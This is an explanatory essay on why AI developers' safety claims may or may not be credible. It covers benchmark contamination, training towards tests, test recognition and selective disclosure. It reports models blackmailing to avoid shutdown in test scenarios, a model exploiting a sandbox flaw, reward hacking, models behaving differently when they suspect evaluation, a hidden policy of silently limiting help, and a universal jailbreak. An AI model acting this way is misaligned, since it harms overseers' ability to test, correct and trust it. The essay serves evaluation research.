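# When AI safety claims stop being credible, and how developers respond

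## What a safety claim is and what makes it believable

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build large AI models and sell access to them. The most capable models write software, plan experiments and operate computers with little supervision. Many researchers and officials fear that these abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical networks, or that a model might act against the wishes of the people running it. Developers respond publicly with safety claims, which are statements that a model, a safeguard, a company practice or a future action keeps risk low.

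Most safety claims appear in a few standard documents. A system card is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. A frontier safety framework is a published policy on how the developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, so it is partly a promise. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which contain step-by-step arguments. The chapter on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

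### Four kinds of claim

A capability claim is about what a model can do. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it judged that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological danger. Expert teams had worked through hard research scenarios with the model's help, and graders had scored their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, though graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the company's Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, accepts the judgment but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

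Safeguard claims concern how well a protection works. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 for everybody and Claude Mythos 5.2 for organisations that apply for access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to all users. By relying on these safeguards, Anthropic concedes that the model could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the case for general release depends on the safeguards holding when people attack them.

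A claim about company practice describes what staff and internal systems do from day to day. Anthropic's August report, for example, describes a review of each model before internal use and automated monitoring of what models do inside the company. Outsiders can rarely observe such routines, and the company itself can lose track of them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights the report's disclosure that a classifier (a program that flags dangerous material) had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

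When someone makes a claim about future conduct, the only evidence for it is the speaker's record and incentives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would grant outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety. He was describing what people now call embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The pilot programme that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

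Outsiders can check some of the four kinds of safety claim more easily than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes a two-stage process in which companies assess capabilities and then mitigations, with outsiders helping at either stage. An outsider with access can rerun a capability test or attack a safeguard. Claims about a company's practices are harder to check because, as the Forum concedes, documentation describes intended designs rather than what actually operates.

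### One claim from test to audience

In 2026 outsiders could follow most of the history of one Anthropic claim, that AI was speeding up the company's research but not enough to cross a danger threshold in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for crossing it. Overall progress in capabilities must run, or be expected to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating research rather than, say, more computing power. The threshold matters because models that help build their successors could improve faster than anyone can check them.

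The internal evidence included a composite score that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored so near the top that the tests no longer registered improvement. In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was also "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that the company found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. The gap between the two versions comes close to selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable results and withholding others without saying anything false. However, Anthropic did admit in the public version that its confidence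 had fallen.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, then carried out a third-party evaluation, which is a test or review by an organisation outside the developer. METR takes no payment for its work, though companies give it access and computing credits, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). Its researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff for about eleven weeks, but did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low and thought it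 plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Four days after METR published, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and, in the system card, again declined to treat the threshold as crossed. Mowshowitz and Cotra both rejected that decision. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic put the claim more bluntly to investors. Cotra notes that, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, it stated in its registration filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The wording may be blunter because a company that leaves a material risk out of such a filing invites lawsuits. For investors deciding whether to buy and at what price, a doubling of research speed is a commercial attraction as well as a hazard.

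Customers decide whether to build on a model and which tasks to give it, and some read system cards closely. The programmer Willison recounts an outcry over a policy in the card for Claude Fable 5, an earlier version. Under that policy, the model would limit certain help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible.

Governments decide whether to leave a developer alone, demand audits or restrict a model. Chan and Huamani write that US officials have relied primarily on developers for information about AI's risks, and that the Trump administration has encouraged developers to police themselves. Officials can still act abruptly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to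 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits.

Employees use safety claims to decide whether to stay and whether to object. They see more than outsiders, yet Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Rivals read the same documents to judge how fast they must move, and because of this, other readers may be shown less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying the material could speed up other developers.

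### Why using a model does not settle the matter

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can see a shirt's colour before paying and can judge a meal by eating it. With a credence good, the buyer cannot judge the quality even after use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient recovers but still does not know whether the operation was necessary.

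An AI company's customers can judge a model's performance by using it, but protection against rare, severe harm is much harder to judge from experience. A customer whose model has never helped anyone build a weapon cannot tell whether the safeguards are strong or whether nobody capable has tried to break them. A failure may harm people who had no part in the purchase, and a safeguard can lapse for months without visible signs. Some of the relevant models never reach customers. In August 2026, Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best product, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

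When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, customers with early access had already run their own tests of the product, but the announcement's claim of a low rate of misaligned behaviour relied on Anthropic's own assessment.

Safety is only partly a credence good. Users notice when a model lies to them or deletes their files, and outside testers catch some faults. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that a testing partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. But even experts cannot fully judge safety against severe risks. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, Britain's state-run AI Security Institute offered independent checks of company claims but considered the science too young to certify a system as safe. METR's wide range of estimates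 in late 2026 suggests that measurement remains difficult.

### Credibility as a calculation

Since buyers cannot observe safety directly, they have to infer it from what developers say and do. Credibility is how far a claim should move a reasonable listener, given how often the claim would be made if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

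P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

Here P(safe) is the listener's belief before the test, and P(safe | pass) is the belief after learning that the system passed.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 systems are safe, and that safe systems pass a certain test 95% of the time while unsafe ones pass 20% of the time. Then 665 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones pass, so a pass raises belief in a system's safety from 70% to about 92% (665 of 725).

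If unsafe systems instead pass 90% of the time and nothing else changes, 270 unsafe systems pass along with the same 665 safe ones, and the listener's belief that a passing system is safe reaches only about 71%. The developer can still truthfully report a pass, and safe systems still pass 95% of the time, but the listener learns almost nothing from the result.

How much a test is worth depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which is 95 to 20, or 4.75, for the first test and about 1.06 for the second. A sceptic who starts out 30% confident in the claim would be about 67% confident after a pass on the first test and about 31% confident after a pass on the second. Listeners with very different starting beliefs can agree on the ratio, and therefore on how much a test is worth.

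These figures are invented, and nobody has the tally of safe and unsafe frontier models needed to compute real ones. In practice, reviewers argue about how often unsafe systems would pass a test by looking at how the test works. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of checking whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. Benchmark contamination, in which test questions or close copies reach a model's training data and raise its score, can also make a good result less informative.

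The same arithmetic applies when a model is used without incident. Suppose an unsafe model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year and a safe one has none. A year without disaster then raises confidence that the model is safe from 70% to only 70.2%.

The likelihood ratio applies to plain statements too. If all developers, careful and careless, announce that safety comes first, the ratio is one, and the announcement gives outsiders no reason to change their beliefs about which developers are careful. Economists call this pooling. The two types separate when they act differently enough for outsiders to tell them apart.

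Cheap talk is a statement that nobody can check and that is equally easy to make whether it is true or false. A developer's claim that "we take safety seriously" is cheap talk even when it is sincere.

Verifiable disclosure is evidence that the listener can examine, such as raw test records or access to the model. A developer can withhold this evidence but cannot easily fake it.

A costly signal is an action that is informative because it would cost a careless developer more than a careful one. An expensive action that costs both the same is not informative, since a careless developer with enough money could also take it.

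A credible commitment is a promise that its maker will still have reason to keep when the time comes. A pledge to stop training at some threshold is credible if the penalty for breaking it would exceed the profit from continuing.

### False, uncheckable and disbelieved claims

A listener may reject a safety claim because it is false, because nobody can check it, or because it is true but poorly supported, and each problem needs a different fix.

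False safety claims need correcting even when the company didn't lie. Anthropic was wrong about its own protection, and after finding the gap in its classifier, it raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Safety-washing is presenting work or results as evidence of safety when they are not, and it can mislead people even if every statement is accurate. The essay *Beware safety-washing* describes a firm that starts a safety team and features it in the media without giving it much power.

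A claim that people can't check may well be true, but they have to take it on trust unless they get wider access. METR's researchers judged that by October 2026, AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace, but much of their reasoning is redacted. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR itself considered ideal.

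A safety claim can be true even when the developer's evidence for it is unpersuasive. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the survey too small and its questions too coarse; Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's reviewers wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. They accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

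## How test results stop telling safe systems from unsafe ones

A safety test is useful when unsafe systems fail it much more often than safe ones, and it becomes less useful as their pass rates converge. Pass rates can converge even if the questions stay the same. Researchers measured this convergence closely in 2025 and 2026, mostly on public tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge, because outsiders can rerun those.

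Their results need some care when applied to safety, because passing means different things on different tests. A model passes a behaviour test, such as one that gives it a chance to blackmail somebody, by behaving well. It passes a dangerous-capability test by scoring low, which supports the claim that it could do little harm. Familiarity with the questions makes a model look safer on the behaviour test and more dangerous on the capability test.

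### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text, much of it copied from the web, which also contains the questions and answers of many benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways for test items to get into training data. A developer's web crawler may collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Collections of sample questions and answers for later training may include items like those on the test. Somebody may also add the test on purpose to raise a score. Developers can search their data for runs of words that also appear in the benchmark, but this misses paraphrases, which keep the substance of a question while sharing few such runs.

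Another way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same style and difficulty and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They commissioned about a thousand new problems from human writers and called the set GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on it, while the leading models of the time showed little drop. Models that more readily reproduced GSM8K's wording tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was at least partly responsible.

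Researchers have to add contamination deliberately to measure its effect in isolation. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three copies of a small open model on six benchmarks. The first was trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5%. The second was trained on 10,000 clean examples plus the six benchmarks themselves, repeated three times, and averaged 53.3%. The third was trained on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 61.2%. Relative to the first copy, the contaminated copy gained more than half as much as the third did, with about 1% as much data.

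OpenAI has retired SWE-bench Verified, a prominent benchmark, partly because of contamination. The benchmark contains 500 real software problems from open-source projects, and a model solves each one by writing a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to do such work as a key component of the "Medium" level for model autonomy in the company's risk framework, so the scores bore on safety decisions as well as marketing.

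Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI first noticed a problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter it recalled from later release notes. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the task description did not explicitly ask for it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the task, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

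*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports the heaviest contamination on record. It examined four Chinese base models, which have gone through only the first and largest stage of training. The experimenters gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. A question counted as leaked only if its full text, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched the original, apart from capitals and spacing.

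By that strict rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and reproduced a typo from the HumanEval original. DeepSeek's model leaked under 1% of GSM8K and 9% of HumanEval. When the experimenters marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. A model might be able to solve some of the questions it has memorised, so the detected leaks could have added well under 16.6 points to ERNIE's average.

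Two months earlier, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) had reached a milder conclusion from 47 public models. Contamination mostly raised scores across the board, so the order of the models seldom changed. The researchers compared each model's performance on original questions and on paraphrases of them, a method they calibrated on 74 models that they or others had fine-tuned under known conditions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) found that suspicious gains varied more between models, enough for two similar scores to deserve different degrees of trust. ERNIE may be one of the rare models whose rank contamination does change, which would be consistent with the study of 47 models.

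Inflated test scores matter for safety even when they leave the ranking of models intact. A customer choosing between two models mostly needs the ranking, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough compares its score with a fixed threshold, and inflation shifts every score relative to that threshold. On a test for dangerous capability, the error is on the side of caution, because the model looks more capable than it is. On a behaviour test, a model trained on the scenario and on commentary about how it should have acted can pass without being any safer in other situations.

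### Training towards the test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train on problems that closely resemble them. In 2025 Anthropic published a case study on fictional dilemmas in which models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix the behaviour. The experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had both finished their initial training before the case study appeared, so neither could have read about the test.

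The researchers first trained against the test by having Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and keeping responses in which the AI declined. Training on about 10,000 of these examples reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about ethics and values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

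Training on scenarios so close to the test improved results on the test itself, but it did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations. Quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. With 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations, the researchers matched the improvement that had taken about 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the audit.

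Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the dilemmas, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them, scored 0% on the same family of tests. An outsider with only the blackmail scores would have rated the two models as equals, yet Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

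Coding tests show a similar gap. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier experiment that changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop could be because the altered tasks were more difficult. But when the experimenters asked the Kimi model to list its instructions for a task on harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, it included four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked but the instructions did not contain, which is harder to explain away.

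Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He gives this as one reason for the new priorities of his interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models.

Training against safety tests sometimes produces improvements that carry over to other tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in long audit conversations and on larger models. One difference from the blackmail experiments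 is that the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, including three for privacy violations, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). A shortcut that works on one test is less likely to work on three with different designs.

Readers can't judge a good score on a test that a developer has trained towards unless they know how closely the training resembled the test and how the model did on tests that the developer kept out of development. Anthropic published both for its blackmail dilemmas, but an outsider could not have worked out either from the score alone.

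### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Some tests labelled as safety tests mostly measure general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how much popular safety benchmarks show about a model beyond its general capability. They collected dozens of models' scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. This score accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

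Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark. The last two models each differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.9, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Anyone who knew the capability ranking would learn very little from the safety ranking.

Scores on several safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. ETHICS, which tests moral judgment, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, both had correlations with capability of around 0.8. On WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe.

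A developer that spends nothing on safety can expect its next model to score better on a safety benchmark like TruthfulQA simply because the model is bigger. Scores then improve for both careful and careless developers, so they are little help in telling the two apart. A company that attributes this increase to its safety work is safety-washing.

A fair reply is that some safety properties do improve with capability. A model that knows more will repeat fewer falsehoods, and one that understands instructions better will delete fewer files by mistake. Users benefit whether or not anyone was trying to make the model safer. Ren and colleagues can accept this because they are concerned with what counts as progress in safety research. They want the field to focus on goals that researchers can empirically separate from general capability.

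The reply works only for some claims. A high TruthfulQA score is decent evidence that a model repeats few misconceptions, but poor evidence that its developer is careful. It is also poor evidence about severe risks, where greater ability may make a model more dangerous. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agents had to improve safety scores while largely preserving general capability, so an improvement can't be a by-product of a more capable model.

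Test results can also mislead when the tests mark correct answers as wrong. Before it retired SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had engineers audit 138 of the tasks that its o3 model often failed. They found that 82 of them (59.4%) had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible. One test required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Such faults matter more in a risk assessment than in a comparison between models, because a model that should have crossed a capability threshold may score below it, allowing an unsafe system to pass.

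### Models that recognise a test

All the problems so far arise before testing starts. A capable model can also notice that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. A developer runs 50 separate scenarios and calls the model safe if it sees no misbehaviour. If the model recognises none of the scenarios as tests, its chance of passing is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. If it recognises half, the chance is about 7%, and if it recognises nine in ten, about 60%. A safe model always passes, so the ratio of its pass rate to the unsafe model's falls from nearly 200 to about 14 and then to below 2. The developer's chance of catching the unsafe model falls mostly in the last stretch, when the model already recognises most of the scenarios.

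No published figure shows how often real models in general recognise tests, and the rate depends heavily on how realistic the test is. Individual findings suggest it can be high. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo gave the model reason to believe that if it scored high, its developer might block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. The correct answers could therefore come from a model that does not sandbag or from one that recognised the test's purpose.

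Apollo could count those cases because the model stated its suspicion, but some models do not. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in ordinary language, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain some information about the activity. In some cases the descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being tested, although it had not said so. The training does not guarantee that the descriptions are accurate, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

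Written reasoning may become a worse guide to whether a model recognises tests. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If auditors find fewer mentions of testing in a new model's reasoning, they can't assume the model recognises fewer tests.

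Models also change their answers depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, that kept the tasks the same and varied the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies, who are often the people running safety tests. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this was no longer visible in newer ones.

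A model can recognize a test without any intent to deceive. For *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the biology software company LatchBio read many of its 2,544 recorded runs of Moonshot's Kimi-K3. The model constantly referred to a "grader", even where none existed, and spent much of its effort guessing what the test writer wanted. Training that rewards high scores could produce this habit, which would distort a safety test as surely as a deliberate plan to deceive would.

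### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified this score on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and that the model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. Both scores are genuine, but a reader who sees one without its set-up will misjudge the model.

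Much of the variation comes from the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, keeps track of its earlier work and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI reports in its playbook that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier steps and kept the important ones available. Results also depend on how many tokens the model can use. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the token limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the higher limit.

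When a test is meant to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, a weak set-up produces a false pass. The developer reports that the model failed the task, but an attacker with better software and a larger budget then succeeds. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a result as a lower bound on the model's ability whenever performance is still improving. This advice is sound for risk assessment, though it also suits OpenAI commercially, because a stronger set-up raises its models' scores in product comparisons.

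Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern that got past its protections on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. They built a custom harness that carried the pattern from one turn to the next. A test with simple one-off prompts would have supported a much narrower claim about the safeguards than OpenAI would want to make.

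Scoring rules can affect test results as much as software does. METR estimates the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring to get credit without doing the work. Counting only legitimate successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Whether the lower figure is the right one depends on the question. It is better evidence of the model's ability to do the work legitimately, but the cheating is also a safety concern.

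### Private, fresh and rotating tests

Evaluators can keep their questions secret, write new ones or replace them regularly. OpenAI's playbook recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether the model can recite details of a task before it solves anything. For tests that have to be public, the company suggests password protection and canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters placed in a file so that developers can find it and remove it from their training data. A canary only helps if developers filter for it, and a copy or paraphrase of the test may leave it out.

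New tests quickly become less reliable. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and derived data sets soon after release, which makes them hard to exclude from later training. An agent that can browse the web may not need to have trained on the answers, because it can look them up during the test.

Faulty tasks can also make test results unreliable. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks and fewer signs of contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions,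 and others accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI could audit those tasks because it had access to them. If a private test had the same faults, outsiders could not find them and would have to trust whoever wrote and marked the test. Secrecy protects a test from contamination but makes its results harder to check. The test also becomes less secret with use, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there. After that, whether the questions stay secret depends on how the developer handles its logs.

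Rotating test questions makes it harder to compare results over time. If this year's model does better than last year's on different questions, the questions may have been easier. When METR enlarged its task set and changed its testing software, it dealt with this problem by announcing the change and rerunning models with the new setup. Rerunning models costs money and requires continued access to the older ones. Tasks written by experts and marked by trained reviewers, which OpenAI favours for some of its newer tests, are also expensive.

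None of these repairs prevents a model from recognising a test, because a secret question can still look artificial. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour in situations it does not recognise as tests. Ordinary customer use would provide such samples. Steinhardt was not convinced by such random sampling, because it does not let auditors anticipate new problems.

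## What developers leave out, and what silence tells

Readers of a system card see only the results the developer chose to publish. If the developer would have withheld a bad result, readers learn little from a good one, even when the test separates safe systems from unsafe ones. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in firms that sell shares or goods, and their earliest result suggests that hiding bad news shouldn't work at all.

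### Why bad results should come out

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose every developer's model has a safety quality between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. The developer knows this value and can prove it for free. It may stay silent but cannot lie. Customers pay according to the quality they expect.

If only developers above 90 publish at first, the silent ones average 45, so customers treat each of them as a 45. A developer at 80 loses 35 points by staying silent, so it publishes, and so does everyone else above 45. The silent group now runs from 0 to 45 and averages 22.5, which gives everyone above 22.5 a reason to publish. The next average is 11.25, and the process continues until only a developer at exactly 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

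Economists call this unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves that the process cannot stop halfway. Wherever the cut-off for publishing lies, the developers just below it are above the average of those who stay silent, so they would do better to publish.

If AI developers behaved like this, customers would not need to trust them or force them to publish anything, because they could assume the worst about whatever was missing. But the argument assumes that publishing costs nothing, that customers notice gaps and respond to small differences in quality, and that everyone knows the developer has a result, all of which are doubtful in AI.

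### Costs, inattention and yes-or-no decisions

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a cost of disclosure, which could be the expense of producing and verifying the evidence or the harm from letting rivals see it. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing costs 10 points, a developer at quality 20 nets 10 by publishing. It also gets 10 by staying silent, because customers value silence at the average quality of the developers below 20. Only developers above 20 therefore publish. More generally, the cut-off is twice the cost, and customers value silence at the cost itself. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody publishes.

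Customers in these models are right on average, so disclosure moves money between developers without raising the total they receive. Smith points out that developers as a group would therefore be better off if they could all commit to silence and save the cost of disclosure, even where outsiders would benefit from the information.

Silence also protects developers when customers don't pay attention to what is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which one player, the sender, had private information and could disclose it to another, the receiver, or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and the amount they withheld closely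 followed those beliefs.

A small share of trusting customers can raise the cut-off considerably. Suppose a quarter of customers infer nothing from silence and value a silent developer at 50, while the rest reason correctly. The cut-off is then 20, because the trusting quarter value a silent developer at 50 and the others at 10, for an average of 20. If half of customers are trusting, the cut-off rises to 33.

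Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback, and buyers of AI models get little such feedback on severe risks.

Customers may also face a yes-or-no choice. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, explain that unravelling depends on the audience being able to respond by degrees, such as by buying slightly more from a slightly better seller. Suppose instead that a regulator approves any model whose expected quality is at least 60, that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that developers can make true but vague statements. Every developer above 20 proves only that it is above 20. Their average is 60, so the regulator approves them all. A developer at 95 would gain nothing from publishing its exact score, and because it doesn't publish, the regulator can't distinguish it from a developer at 25.

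In much reporting on severe risks, a developer states that a model falls below a danger threshold, and the decision to release depends on that statement rather than on how far below the threshold the model falls.

### When nobody knows whether a result exists

A developer may be silent because it has nothing to publish. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information that would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings, such as earnings forecasts. In Dye's model, managers sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors cannot tell them apart from managers with no news.

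Suppose 1,000 developers have quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and half of them hold a test result. The 500 without a result have to stay silent, and they average 50. Of the 500 with a result, those below some cut-off also stay silent. The cut-off is the quality at which a developer gets the same by publishing as by staying silent, which is about 41. About 207 developers hold a result below that level, and they average about 21. The 707 silent developers therefore average about 41, which is what a developer at the cut-off would get by publishing.

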